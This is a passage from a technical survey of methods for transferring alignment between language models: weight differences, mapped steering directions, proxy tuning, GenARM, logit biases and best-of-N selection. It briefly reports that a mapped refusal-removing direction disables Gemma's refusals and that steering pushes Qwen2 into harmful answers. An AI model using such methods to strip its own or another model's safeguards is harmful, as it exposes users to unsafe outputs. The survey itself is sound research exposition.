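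In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method to align models in new languages. They trained Llama 2 13B further on Traditional Chinese text, then added the difference between Meta's English chat model and its base model. GPT-4 gave the resulting model 7.03 out of 10 on 80 translated questions, compared with 6.13 for supervised training on about 80,000 Chinese examples. On prompts inviting insults, 13.5% of answers were unsafe with the added difference, 66% with supervised training and 7.5% with both.

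The difference also carried over some of the chat model's tendency to answer in English. On another Chinese version of Llama, only 20.9% of the answers to safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the difference fixed the language problem but raised the unsafe rate on insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the developers fine-tuned the model in Chinese first, the halved difference worked well for both language and safety. They could not compare these results with running RLHF in Chinese, because Meta had not released its preference data.

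### Transfer between versions of a model

*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) moved differences between Llama 3.0 and 3.1. Meta calls its aligned versions "Instruct", and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| 8B model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 base | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base plus the 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
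| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

The merged model follows instructions far better than the base model and slightly better than Llama 3.1 Instruct. But on the other three tests, it scores almost the same as Llama 3.0 Instruct, which the developer already had.

The same problem affects a more widely quoted result. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a merged 70B model reached about 95% of Llama 3.1 Instruct's average performance. Across the paper's twelve tests, the merged model averages 75.9 and Llama 3.1 Instruct 80.1, but the older Llama 3 Instruct averages 76.2. At 70B, the merge therefore gained nothing on average over Llama 3 Instruct, while at 8B it gained about one point.

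The method is most useful when the new base model has an ability the old aligned model lacks, such as fluent Chinese. It can also help when the difference comes from better training. For example, adding Llama 3.1's difference to the older Llama 3.0 base scored 44.7 on MATH, compared with 28.8 for Llama 3.0 Instruct.

Copying can fail even when one model is a direct ancestor of the other. Lin and colleagues took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics examples. They then added the resulting change in each checkpoint's weights to the other checkpoints. Fine-tuning raised the last checkpoint's own score on GSM8K problems from 65.5% to 75.5%.

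| Difference added to the last checkpoint | GSM8K |
| --- | --- |
| From the fourth checkpoint | 77.1 |
| From the third | 70.3 |
| From the second | 17.3 |
| From the first | 19.6 |

The difference from the fourth checkpoint did slightly better than training directly, while the differences from the first two ruined the model. Lin and colleagues suggest that transfer works when a straight line between the two models' weights passes only through models that also perform well. A developer can't easily tell from the version numbers whether this holds, so the merged model needs testing before use.

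A bad merge can still be a good starting point. Lin and colleagues added each of the four differences separately to the last checkpoint and then fine-tuned it, reaching between 77.2% and 78.8%. Part of the gain over direct training may come from using the same examples twice, once for the difference and once for the new model.

Two methods from 2026 try to remove the requirement that shapes match. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) looks for a weight change that has the same effect on the new model's activations as the original change had on the old model's. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) starts from the fact that training builds up a weight change out of products of input activations and output gradients. It fits one map for each side, so a change $\Delta W$ becomes roughly

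$$\Delta W' = Q_{\text{out}}\, \Delta W\, Q_{\text{in}}^{\top}.$$

In the small example above, $Q_{\text{out}}$ would swap the two rows, moving the added 1 to the bottom-left entry and producing the intended $3x_1 - 3x_2$. Fitting the maps takes one forward and backward pass on a small set of examples. The method beat earlier transfer methods on vision and language benchmarks, including when the models differed in width and depth, but this is easier than matching a model trained directly on preferences.

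### Moving a steering direction

Activation steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's calculations while it writes. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h$. To find a direction for a behavior, researchers usually average the hidden states over examples that show it and subtract the average over examples that do not. They then add the resulting vector $v$ to the hidden state, multiplied by a chosen strength:

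$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The numbers in two models' hidden states have different meanings, and often there are different numbers of them. To move a direction from model A to model B, researchers run the same texts through both and use regression to fit a map between the hidden states:

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad v_B = M v_A$$

The constant $b$ cancels because $v_A$ is a difference between two averages. $M$ need not be square. For example, the $M$ that maps from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 rows and 2,304 columns.

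Copying alignment can work well between models of the same family. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) transferred a direction that stops Gemma from refusing harmful requests. It had about the same effect on the 9B model as that model's own direction, although they tested only 15 answers at each strength. The method can therefore remove alignment as well as add it. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fitted the map on the vectors that models use to score output tokens, and steered Llama 3 8B with directions from the 1B and 3B models.

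Results for other behaviors are less consistent. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred directions that make Gemma answer in a particular language. The directions worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. Directions for following format instructions were weaker.

### Between families

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred steering directions for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 7B. A direction from another model seemed to work about as well as the model's own. Qwen2 gave harmful answers to none of the test prompts without steering, 88% with its own direction and 90% with Llama 2's. The probability that Llama 2 chose the answer that accepts correction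 from people rose from 64% to 91% with either its own direction or Qwen2's. Some directions had very little effect in any model. For example, sycophancy in Llama 2 rose by only about one point, whichever model the direction came from.

However, the main experiments fitted the map on the same examples that defined the direction. If there are fewer examples than numbers in the hidden state, regression can fit every example exactly, and the mapped average difference then equals the target model's own even if the two models share no structure. This may explain much of the close match. Huang and colleagues also report that a map fitted on one concept's examples works for other concepts, which is better evidence of shared structure.

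In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts, mostly unrelated to the behaviors they wanted to change. They also compared directions at equal side effects, measured by the KL divergence that steering caused on neutral sentences, so that a direction would not look better just because it disturbed the model more.

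| Behavior | Share of the effect of the target's own direction |
| --- | --- |
| Truthfulness and sentiment | 44–93% |
| Saying "I don't know" instead of giving an uncertain wrong answer | 30–79% |

A mapped direction usually works between families, but it often loses a third or more of its effect. Some of the loss may come from the maps, which fitted the test texts worse than neutral text. Even the target model's own direction has little effect on confident errors, which are arguably the more harmful ones. It turned only 2 to 5 percentage points more of them into "I don't know", compared with 18 to 44 points more of the uncertain errors, depending on the model.

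These are all narrow behaviors, and general preferences are harder to capture with one direction. *Alignment, Simplified* (Adila, Shin and colleagues, 2024) computed average-difference directions from the HH-RLHF preference data for four base models and four tasks. The directions helped in only 9 of 16 cases, even though each was used in the model it came from. The paper's own method, AlignEZ, finds several directions in each model from the model's own answers. It helped in 14 cases, but GPT-4 preferred its answers only 7.2 points more often than it preferred the original ones, a win rate of about 54% if ties count as half.

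### Training the intervention on preferences

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, replace the fixed direction with one that depends on the text so far. They train a small three-layer network $V$ to estimate, from the hidden state, how good the finished answer will be. The language model's weights stay fixed. Before each token, the method looks for an adjustment $u$ that raises the estimate, by repeating the step

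$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha \nabla V(h + u)$$

100 times.

An earlier method, RE-Control, trained $V$ only to predict a reward model's scores for the model's own answers. Pref-CTRL adds a loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma\big(V(h_w) - V(h_l)\big)$$

$h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states at the end of the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used to train ordinary reward models, applied to hidden states instead of text. A third loss keeps the estimate for the model's own answer close to the estimate for the preferred one. Without this third loss, the method sometimes did worse than RE-Control, perhaps because it raised the estimate in ways that did not improve the answer.

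The table shows how often GPT-5.1 preferred each method's answers to the preferred answers in the dataset.

| Model | Dataset | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna 7B | SHP | 53.5 | 53.7 | 56.3 |
| Hermes 3 8B | SHP | 60.9 | 61.4 | 65.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | HH-RLHF | 73.3 | 74.6 | 81.2 |
| Hermes 3 8B | HH-RLHF | 73.1 | 73.6 | 75.8 |

Pref-CTRL scores 2 to 7 points below DPO and at most 1.3 points above RE-Control. Two other judges gave it larger gains over RE-Control in some cases, and one rated it above DPO for Hermes on HH-RLHF. The comparison omits the unmodified models, so it does not show how much any of the three methods improved them.

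Ashrafi and colleagues trained a separate network for each of two models, both descended from Llama, and did not transfer a network from one model to the other. They did test networks trained on one preference dataset with prompts from others, and Pref-CTRL still led RE-Control by about two points.

In principle, a developer could map a new model's hidden states into Vicuna's space and evaluate them with Vicuna's network. Sadeghi and Becker's results only partly support this. Directions that detect a concept kept 81–91% of their above-chance accuracy after mapping. But within a single model, steering along the direction that best detected truthfulness had only 21–64% of the effect of steering along the average difference. For sentiment, the two effects were about equal.

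### Cost and quality compared with retraining

Adding a weight difference takes a few minutes of arithmetic, and the merged model runs as fast as any other of its size. How much compute this saves depends on the training it replaces. Tulu 3's final DPO run on an 8B model took roughly 80 GPU-hours, so a developer with good preference data may prefer to repeat it and get a more reliable result. Reinforcement learning for reasoning takes far more compute. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a 1.5B model would take at least 70,000 GPU-hours. A merge that provides most of the benefit of that training would be well worth testing.

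Anyone who can run the target model and has the prompts can find a steering direction in it with less computation than mapping one from another model, and that direction will probably work better. Bello and colleagues computed their refusal direction from 256 prompts, but used ten million tokens to fit a map for base models. A map is worthwhile mainly for moving many directions, or when the original examples are unavailable. Applying a fixed direction adds almost no computation to an answer, whereas Pref-CTRL adds 100 steps per token, or 20,000 for an answer of 200 tokens, although each step uses only the small network.

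None of this works on a closed model. The user can't add a difference to its weights, and can't read or change its hidden states, so even a perfectly mapped direction can't be applied. Access to token probabilities doesn't solve the problem. A logit bias can imitate a fixed vector added just before the output layer, but steering usually adds its vector near the middle of the model, where later layers make its effect depend on context. Hosted tuning doesn't help either, because the provider accepts training examples, not weight changes. Users can sometimes apply the difference between two models' output probabilities to a closed model, because that model doesn't need to share the other two models' weights or hidden states.

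## Steering token probabilities with a small guide model

One way to steer a target model through its token probabilities is to align a small model and apply the resulting changes in its probabilities to the target model. For example, if alignment doubles the small model's probability for a token after a given text, the user doubles the target model's probability for that token after the same text, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one.

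### Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning

Two groups published this idea within a few months of each other. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) called it emulated fine-tuning in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) called it proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*.

Mitchell and colleagues derive it from the KL-regularized optimum, the target that RLHF and DPO share. As in DPO, the reward is the log of the ratio between the aligned model's probabilities and the reference model's (with β = 1). This is true of any fine-tuned model, even if its developers never used a reward. The reward can therefore come from a small pair of models and reweight a large one:

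$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x)\;\frac{\pi_{\text{small}}^{+}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{small}}^{-}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{small}}^{+}$ is the small model after alignment and $\pi_{\text{small}}^{-}$ is the same model before it. $Z(x)$ is again a sum over every possible answer, so both methods apply the formula one token at a time and rescale at each step. They add the aligned small model's logits to the target model's logits and subtract the unaligned small model's logits.

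Suppose only two tokens can come next.

| Token | Target | Small model before | Small model after | Ratio | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

The target now prefers the second token, but less strongly than the small model does, because its own probabilities still affect the result. Raising the ratios to a power α adjusts the strength of the steering. At α = 2, the new probabilities would be 0.13 and 0.87. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions. Answers became more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at α = 0.4, probably because stronger steering made the model decline more questions.

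When the method rescales a token's probability, it ignores how alignment affected the tokens that may follow. Suppose the target is equally likely to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", and alignment did not change the small model's probabilities for either word. After "Yes", the next token is one of the two in the table. After "No", alignment changed nothing. Under the whole-answer formula, answers that start with "Yes" have a total weight of 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.38 and those that start with "No" have 0.5, so "No" should get 57% of the probability. The token-by-token version leaves both words at 50% because it cannot account for the target often following "Yes" with a continuation that alignment discouraged.

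### Results on Llama 2 and Falcon

Liu and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 2 base models with the 7B chat model and the 7B base model. The table shows win rates on AlpacaFarm, which contains open-ended instructions, and percentage scores on the other tests.

| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70B base | 3.7 | 9.6 | 42.3 | 53.9 |
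| 70B base with 7B guide | 88.0 | 32.0 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| 70B chat | 90.4 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 79.6 |
| 7B chat alone | 82.5 | 23.0 | 55.9 | 81.3 |

Steering with the guide reportedly closes 88% of the gap between the 70B base model and the 70B chat model, averaged over AlpacaFarm, GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a test for toxic text. But a base model barely follows instructions, so almost any chat model would close most of that gap. The 7B chat model is a better baseline, because anyone who can run the guide already has it. The steered 70B model closes 70% of the gap between the 7B and 70B chat models on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM8K and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. It beats both chat models on written TruthfulQA answers.

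Liu and colleagues used a 7B model trained on Python code to steer 13B and 70B models on programming tasks. The steered models did worse than the 7B guide alone in three of four comparisons.

Proxy tuning mostly changes the model's style and how it sets out its reasoning. On TruthfulQA, the tokens it promoted most included "There", as in "There is no scientific", and "provide", as in "I cannot provide". On GSM8K, it raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.13 to the left of an equals sign, where the model decides what to calculate, but by only 0.06 to the right, where there is one correct result.

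Mitchell and colleagues found a similar split between what the small and large models contribute. They steered base models of 65B to 180B from the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families with pairs of 7B models, and had GPT-4 grade answers to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. The steered models achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between a small aligned model and a large one. Helpfulness improved less, though it improved more when a large pair steered a small base model. A small guide therefore seems to lose some of the helpfulness that large-scale alignment adds, and helpfulness is closer than factual accuracy to the purpose of preference alignment.

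GPT-4's grades for factual accuracy are rough. GPT-4 and paid annotators agreed on whether an answer contained an error only 61% of the time, although the researchers sided with GPT-4 in about three-quarters of the disagreements they checked.

Running three models is slower than running one, but the small aligned model can speed up generation by drafting several tokens at a time. The other two models then check the whole draft at once and keep the tokens up to the first disagreement. With eight-token drafts, a steered Llama 2 70B went from about 6 tokens per second to between 14 and 15, compared with about 9 for the 70B model alone.

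Nearly all of these targets were unaligned base models. Providers have already aligned their closed chat models, so a guide's ratio would partly repeat what the target has learned, and the gain should be smaller. Later experiments don't show whether it is. *CoSteer* (2025) uses proxy tuning as a baseline for personalized writing, with 7B and 32B Qwen targets and an 8B Llama target. Its guides learned from supervised examples, and its scores measure overlap with a reference text, so they are weak evidence of which answers people prefer.

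### When the vocabularies differ

The ratio is specific to a token, so all three models must divide text into the same tokens. This requirement is easy to meet within a family such as Llama 2, but models from different families usually don't meet it. OpenAI has published the tokenizer for GPT-4, for example, but a user would also need a pair of small models that use it.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by converting each model's predictions from tokens to bytes, the units in which computers store text. Suppose a model gives the next token "cat" a probability of 0.4, "car" 0.2 and "dog" 0.4. The next byte is then "c" with probability 0.6 and "d" with 0.4. Two models with different tokens can both give probabilities for the same set of bytes, and the proxy-tuning formula works on bytes as it does on tokens.

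The difficulty comes after the first byte, when the text so far may end in the middle of a token. OLMo 2 1B gives " world" a probability of 3% after "Hello". But if the text is "Hello wor", the model gives "ld" only 0.05%, because its training data never split the word there. Hayase and colleagues therefore keep track of every valid way to tokenize the text so far, including tokens that run past its end, and add up their probabilities. The number of possibilities stays small because only the last few tokens can differ.

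They used this method to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B models from a different family, OLMo 2. The models don't need a shared vocabulary, but the method takes more computation because they must generate one byte at a time, and a token usually covers several bytes. It also needs more access than ordinary proxy tuning, because the user must read the target's full list of probabilities after several different tokenizations.

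### Rewards for unfinished answers

A reward model normally scores a finished answer, but steering requires a score for each possible next token. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, write out the exact rule. To sample from the KL-regularized optimum, the user multiplies the reference model's probability for each token $v$ by

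$$Z(x, y_{<t}, v) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\big],$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far and the average is over all the ways the reference model might finish it after $v$. In the "Yes" or "No" example, $Z$ is 0.76 for "Yes" and 1 for "No", which gives "No" the correct 57%. Estimating $Z$ by brute force would take many finished answers for every candidate token, so most methods train a network to predict something like it.

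Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, train a "prefix scorer" $V$ to predict the average reward that the reference model will eventually get from a given point. They then sample from

$$p(v) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{\lambda V(x,\, y_{<t},\, v)},$$

with λ setting the strength. One way to train the scorer is to let the reference model finish many answers and fit $V$ at every position to the final reward. The other is to make each prediction match the average of the predictions one token later, which also works on answers that the reference model did not write.

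An average reward is not quite the same as $Z$. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an average reward of 1, so controlled decoding treats them alike. At β = 1, the exact multipliers are 2.72 and 4.19, which favor the second token. Controlled decoding solves a slightly different problem that penalizes divergence at each token separately.

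The scorer's predictions also depend on which model will finish the answer. If a weak model usually ruins an argument that a stronger one would complete well, a scorer trained on the weak model could steer the stronger model away from that argument. In Mudgal and colleagues' main experiments, the scorer and the base model were both copies of PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, but they report that the benefits carried over to a base model the scorer had not been trained on.

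### GenARM

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, use an ordinary language model as the reward model. An answer's reward is the log probability that this guide, $\pi_r$, gives it, which is a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train the guide on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, so that preferred answers end up with higher sums. Each new token then comes from

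$$p(v) \propto \pi_{\text{target}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\;\pi_r(v \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}.$$

The GenARM paper also proves that log probabilities are general enough to represent any reward. Subtracting the log of the sum of $e^r$ over all answers from any reward function $r$ gives a valid log probability. The subtracted amount is the same for every answer to a prompt, so preferences and the optimum do not change. However, the proof applies to whole answers, while GenARM still rescales at each token and shares proxy tuning's short-sightedness.

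GenARM needs only one small model where proxy tuning needs two, because it does not divide by the guide's probabilities from before training. This can change the result substantially. Suppose training changes the guide's probabilities for two tokens from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, and the target model starts at 0.7 and 0.3. Proxy tuning lowers the first token's probability in the target from 0.7 to 0.51. GenARM at β = 1 raises it to 0.90, because the guide still gives that token a high probability even though training reduced it. With enough training on enough pairs, the guide's original tendencies should stop affecting the result, but a guide that starts as a normal language model and trains briefly will keep many of them.

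GenARM performed well on 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, with a 7B guide and a 7B target. GPT-4 preferred its answers to DPO's in 51.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half, which is a draw because the margin of error is more than 5 points. GenARM won 69% against ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to half-finished answers and often produced gibberish in longer ones. It also won 69% against Transfer-Q, which drafts a continuation for each candidate token and took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7 seconds for GenARM.

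The best evidence that one guide can work for several target models comes from the Tulu 2 family. Xu and colleagues trained a single 7B guide on UltraFeedback and used it to steer the supervised-only Tulu 2 models at 7B, 13B and 70B. They compared the steered models with DPO versions trained separately at each size, also on UltraFeedback.

| Target | Result with the 7B guide on AlpacaEval 2 |
| --- | --- |
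| 7B | Better than DPO |
| 13B | Almost equal to DPO |
| 70B | More than 70% of DPO's gain |

A small guide that sometimes misjudges a much larger model's text would explain the shortfall at 70B. These percentages are more impressive than those for proxy tuning because the starting model already follows instructions. However, the three target models share a vocabulary and had similar training, so the experiment is evidence of transfer between sizes, not between families.

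Users can combine guides by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own power. Xu and colleagues steered a 65B target with 7B guides, one trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, which let the user shift the balance between the two without retraining. Each guide adds computation for every token, so *PARM* (2025) trains one guide to cover several preferences. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate guides. Each guide's influence depends on what the others contribute, up to a limit the user sets, rather than the rewards simply being added up. The method finds the balance by solving a small optimization problem at every step.

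### PALC

A guide would be much cheaper if it did not have to read the text again. Lee and In (2026), in *PALC*, use the work the target has already done. Their module takes the target's hidden state $h$, compresses it and expands it into a correction for every token's logit:

$$\ell \leftarrow \ell + \gamma\, W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{down}}\, h)$$

The correction changes with the context, and γ sets its strength. The module learns from preference pairs while the target's weights stay fixed.

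A third-party summary of *PALC* by Papernotes gives results for one 7B Llama model. PALC's module has 9.2 million parameters and makes the model 8% slower, whereas GenARM made it more than three times slower. With GPT-5 as the judge, PALC won 58% of comparisons against the unmodified model, but only 44% against GenARM and 41% against DPO.

PALC changes only the logits, but it computes the change from the target model's hidden state. Using it therefore requires running the target model, which rules out closed models that expose only token probabilities. Each module also works with only one model's hidden states. PALC is best seen as a lightweight alternative to training an adapter.

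### A single fixed logit bias

Cohen and colleagues tested how much the weakest control of this kind can achieve. Their method adds one fixed vector of biases, δ, to the target model's logits at every step, and it needs no guide model once the vector is ready.

The ideal correction is $\log Z(x, y_{<t}, v)$, which depends on the preceding text. The token "7" may be right after one equals sign and wrong after the next. A fixed vector can match the ideal exactly only if

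$$\log Z(x, y_{<t}, v) = \delta(v) + c(x, y_{<t}),$$

so that the context raises or lowers all tokens together and never changes their relative merits. This is never quite true, but it may be nearly true for habits such as formatting an answer or stopping on time.

To estimate the vector, Cohen and colleagues sample $N$ answers from the target, score them and pick $P$ random positions in each. For every token $v$ they compute

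$$\hat{Z}(v) = \frac{1}{NP} \sum \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_t = v]\; e^{r/\beta}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \delta(v) = \log\big(a + \hat{Z}(v)\big) - \text{mean},$$

where the sum is over the sampled positions, $a$ is a small constant and "mean" is the average of the log term over the vocabulary. Dividing by the token's probability stops common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. For example, suppose the reward counts each correct answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0. In 1,000 sampled positions, a token with a probability of 0.5 turns up about 500 times. If 250 of those are in correct answers, each counts as 2, and the estimate is 0.5. A token with a probability of 0.01 turns up about 10 times. If 6 are in correct answers, each counts as 100, and the estimate is 0.6. One more or one fewer correct answer would change the second estimate to 0.7 or 0.5, so estimates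 for rare tokens are very noisy.

The constant $a$ avoids taking the log of zero for tokens that never appear in a correct answer. But with $a$ = 0.05, it also gives a token whose estimate is 0.3 a bias 1.95 higher than one that never appeared, which multiplies its relative odds by 7. Only 28.5% of the vocabulary appeared in the samples, so the vector favors tokens partly because the model uses them often, whether or not they help.

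#### The reward-gap bound

Cohen and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the improvement in average reward, $J$:

$$J(\delta) - J(0) \;\geq\; \frac{V_0}{R}\big(1 - e^{-R/\beta}\big) \;-\; R\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{8}}$$

Rewards run from 0 to $R$, and $T$ is the length of an answer in tokens. $V_0$ measures how much the reward varies between the target's answers to the same prompt. If all of its answers are equally good, reweighting them gains nothing. ε is the largest error the fixed vector makes anywhere, measured as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all tokens.

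With rewards from 0 to 1 and answers of 800 tokens, the penalty is ten times ε. The variance of such a reward is at most 0.25, and so is the first term. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement only if ε is below 0.025, meaning that the fixed vector must be within about 2.5% of the ideal correction for every token at every point in every answer. A fixed vector is unlikely to come that close on real text. The bound shows what matters (varied answers, short outputs and corrections that don't depend on context), but it does not predict that the method will work. It also doesn't cover the paper's accuracy experiments, which use a reward of minus infinity for wrong answers.

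#### Results by model

Cohen and colleagues tested accuracy only on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its score on the MATH competition problems rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, each give or take about 1.3 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but that is only three more correct answers out of 45. Reinforcement learning through an adapter did better overall. A cruder version of the bias, in which similar tokens shared one of 32 values, had little effect.

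The unmodified model solved 33.9% of GSM8K problems here, whereas Lin and colleagues measured 86.5% for the same model with a different test setup. Many of the failures must therefore have had causes other than bad arithmetic, such as answers that ran on or that the scoring program couldn't read. The improvement seems to have come from fixing such failures. The learned vector's strongest effects fit this explanation, since it promoted the end-of-text marker and suppressed words such as "Question", "Explanation" and "Lesson", which the model tends to write when it drifts into a new exercise or a web page.

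A second set of experiments rewarded short answers to MATH problems. The researchers kept only settings that preserved accuracy on a validation set.

| Model | Average tokens before | With logit bias | With reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 315.8 | 299.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941.0 | 864.2 | 466.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,018.1 | 1,017.6 | 275.9 |

The bias shortened answers by 8% for Llama and 5% for Gemma, and had no measurable effect on Qwen. Each model had its own vector, so the experiment tested whether the method transfers between models, and it transferred only weakly.

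None of these experiments involved preferences between answers. The estimator would accept a reward model's scores without changes, and a fixed vector could probably discourage a phrase that people dislike in every context. But a joke can suit one request and be cruel in reply to another, and a fixed vector applies the same adjustment to both.

### What commercial interfaces permit

In principle, a user can apply proxy tuning without seeing the target's probabilities, by setting a logit bias equal to the log of the guide's ratio. The user can calculate this bias from the small models alone. But the ratios change after every token, so the user would have to send a separate request for each token, or 200 requests for a 200-token answer. The provider would also have to accept biases for thousands of tokens at once and let the model continue a half-written answer.

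In 2024, Liu and colleagues could steer only the first token of GPT-3.5's replies, because OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens and always started a new reply. They therefore used multiple-choice questions about recent news, which need only a one-letter answer, and a guide trained on articles about the questions. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. This shows that a 7B guide can improve a closed model that is far more accurate than the guide itself, but the experiment did not test longer answers.

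| Method | What the user needs from the target | Works on current closed models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy tuning, emulated fine-tuning, controlled decoding, GenARM | New biases or full probabilities at every token, and the ability to continue a partial answer | Not for full answers |
| Byte-level proxy tuning | Full probabilities for several tokenizations of the same text | No |
| PALC | Hidden states | No |
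| Learned logit bias | Probabilities of sampled tokens to learn the vector, then one fixed set of biases | Only on some older models |

A fixed bias can be sent in a single ordinary request, so it is the only one of these methods that suits a commercial interface. Cohen and colleagues cite documentation from OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure and the hosting company Fireworks, all of which listed a logit-bias setting in May 2026. But their experiments used open models and set a bias for every token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 for Llama), and a provider may accept far fewer. OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 don't accept biases, Google's Gemini 3 models don't return the probabilities needed to learn the vector, and OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its API in January 2027.

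Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues argue in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* that access to logits would allow much better adaptation than prompts do. Liu and colleagues also urged providers to share output probabilities, but providers have since shared less. Guide models are therefore mainly useful for open models that are too large for the user to train. Someone who can run a 70B model but not fine-tune it can train a 7B guide and use it on the 70B model the same day.

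## Choosing among several answers

A user with text-only access can't adjust a closed model's token probabilities, but can send it the same prompt several times and keep the best answer. Best-of-N sampling automates this by drawing N answers, scoring each with a reward model and returning the highest-scoring one. How much this helps depends on the answers the closed model writes and how accurately the reward model scores them.

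### How far best-of-N can move a model

Selecting the best of N answers changes the distribution of answers the user sees. Its KL divergence from the target model's own distribution is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, each value of $u$ becomes $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely, and averaging the log of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula above. The formula is exact if every answer has a different score and no single answer is very likely. The limit is 0.64 for N = 4 and 1.84 for N = 16, and each further doubling adds at most 0.69.

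In the earlier three-answer example, the model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns A 13% of the time, B 53% and C 34%. Best-of-16 returns C 81% of the time. The RLHF target depends on the size of the rewards, but best-of-N uses only their order, so these percentages would be the same if C's reward were 200.

Best-of-N can't return an answer that the model didn't draw. If a good answer has a probability of 1%, sixteen draws contain one only about 15% of the time. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give the number of draws that is enough in general. If each answer is good with probability γ, then

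$$N \geq \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

draws include at least one good answer with probability $1-\varepsilon$. For γ = 1% and a 95% chance of success, that is about 300 draws, and the reward model still has to recognize the good one.

### Over-optimization

Drawing more answers can also make the result worse. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are good, and the reward model correctly scores them 1. One answer in 1,000 is bad, but the reward model mistakenly scores it 2. The rest are ordinary and score 0.

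| Answers drawn | Upper limit on KL divergence | Average score of the returned answer | Chance that it is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 34% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.83 | 80% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.06 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 1.63 | 37% |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.00 | 0.03% |

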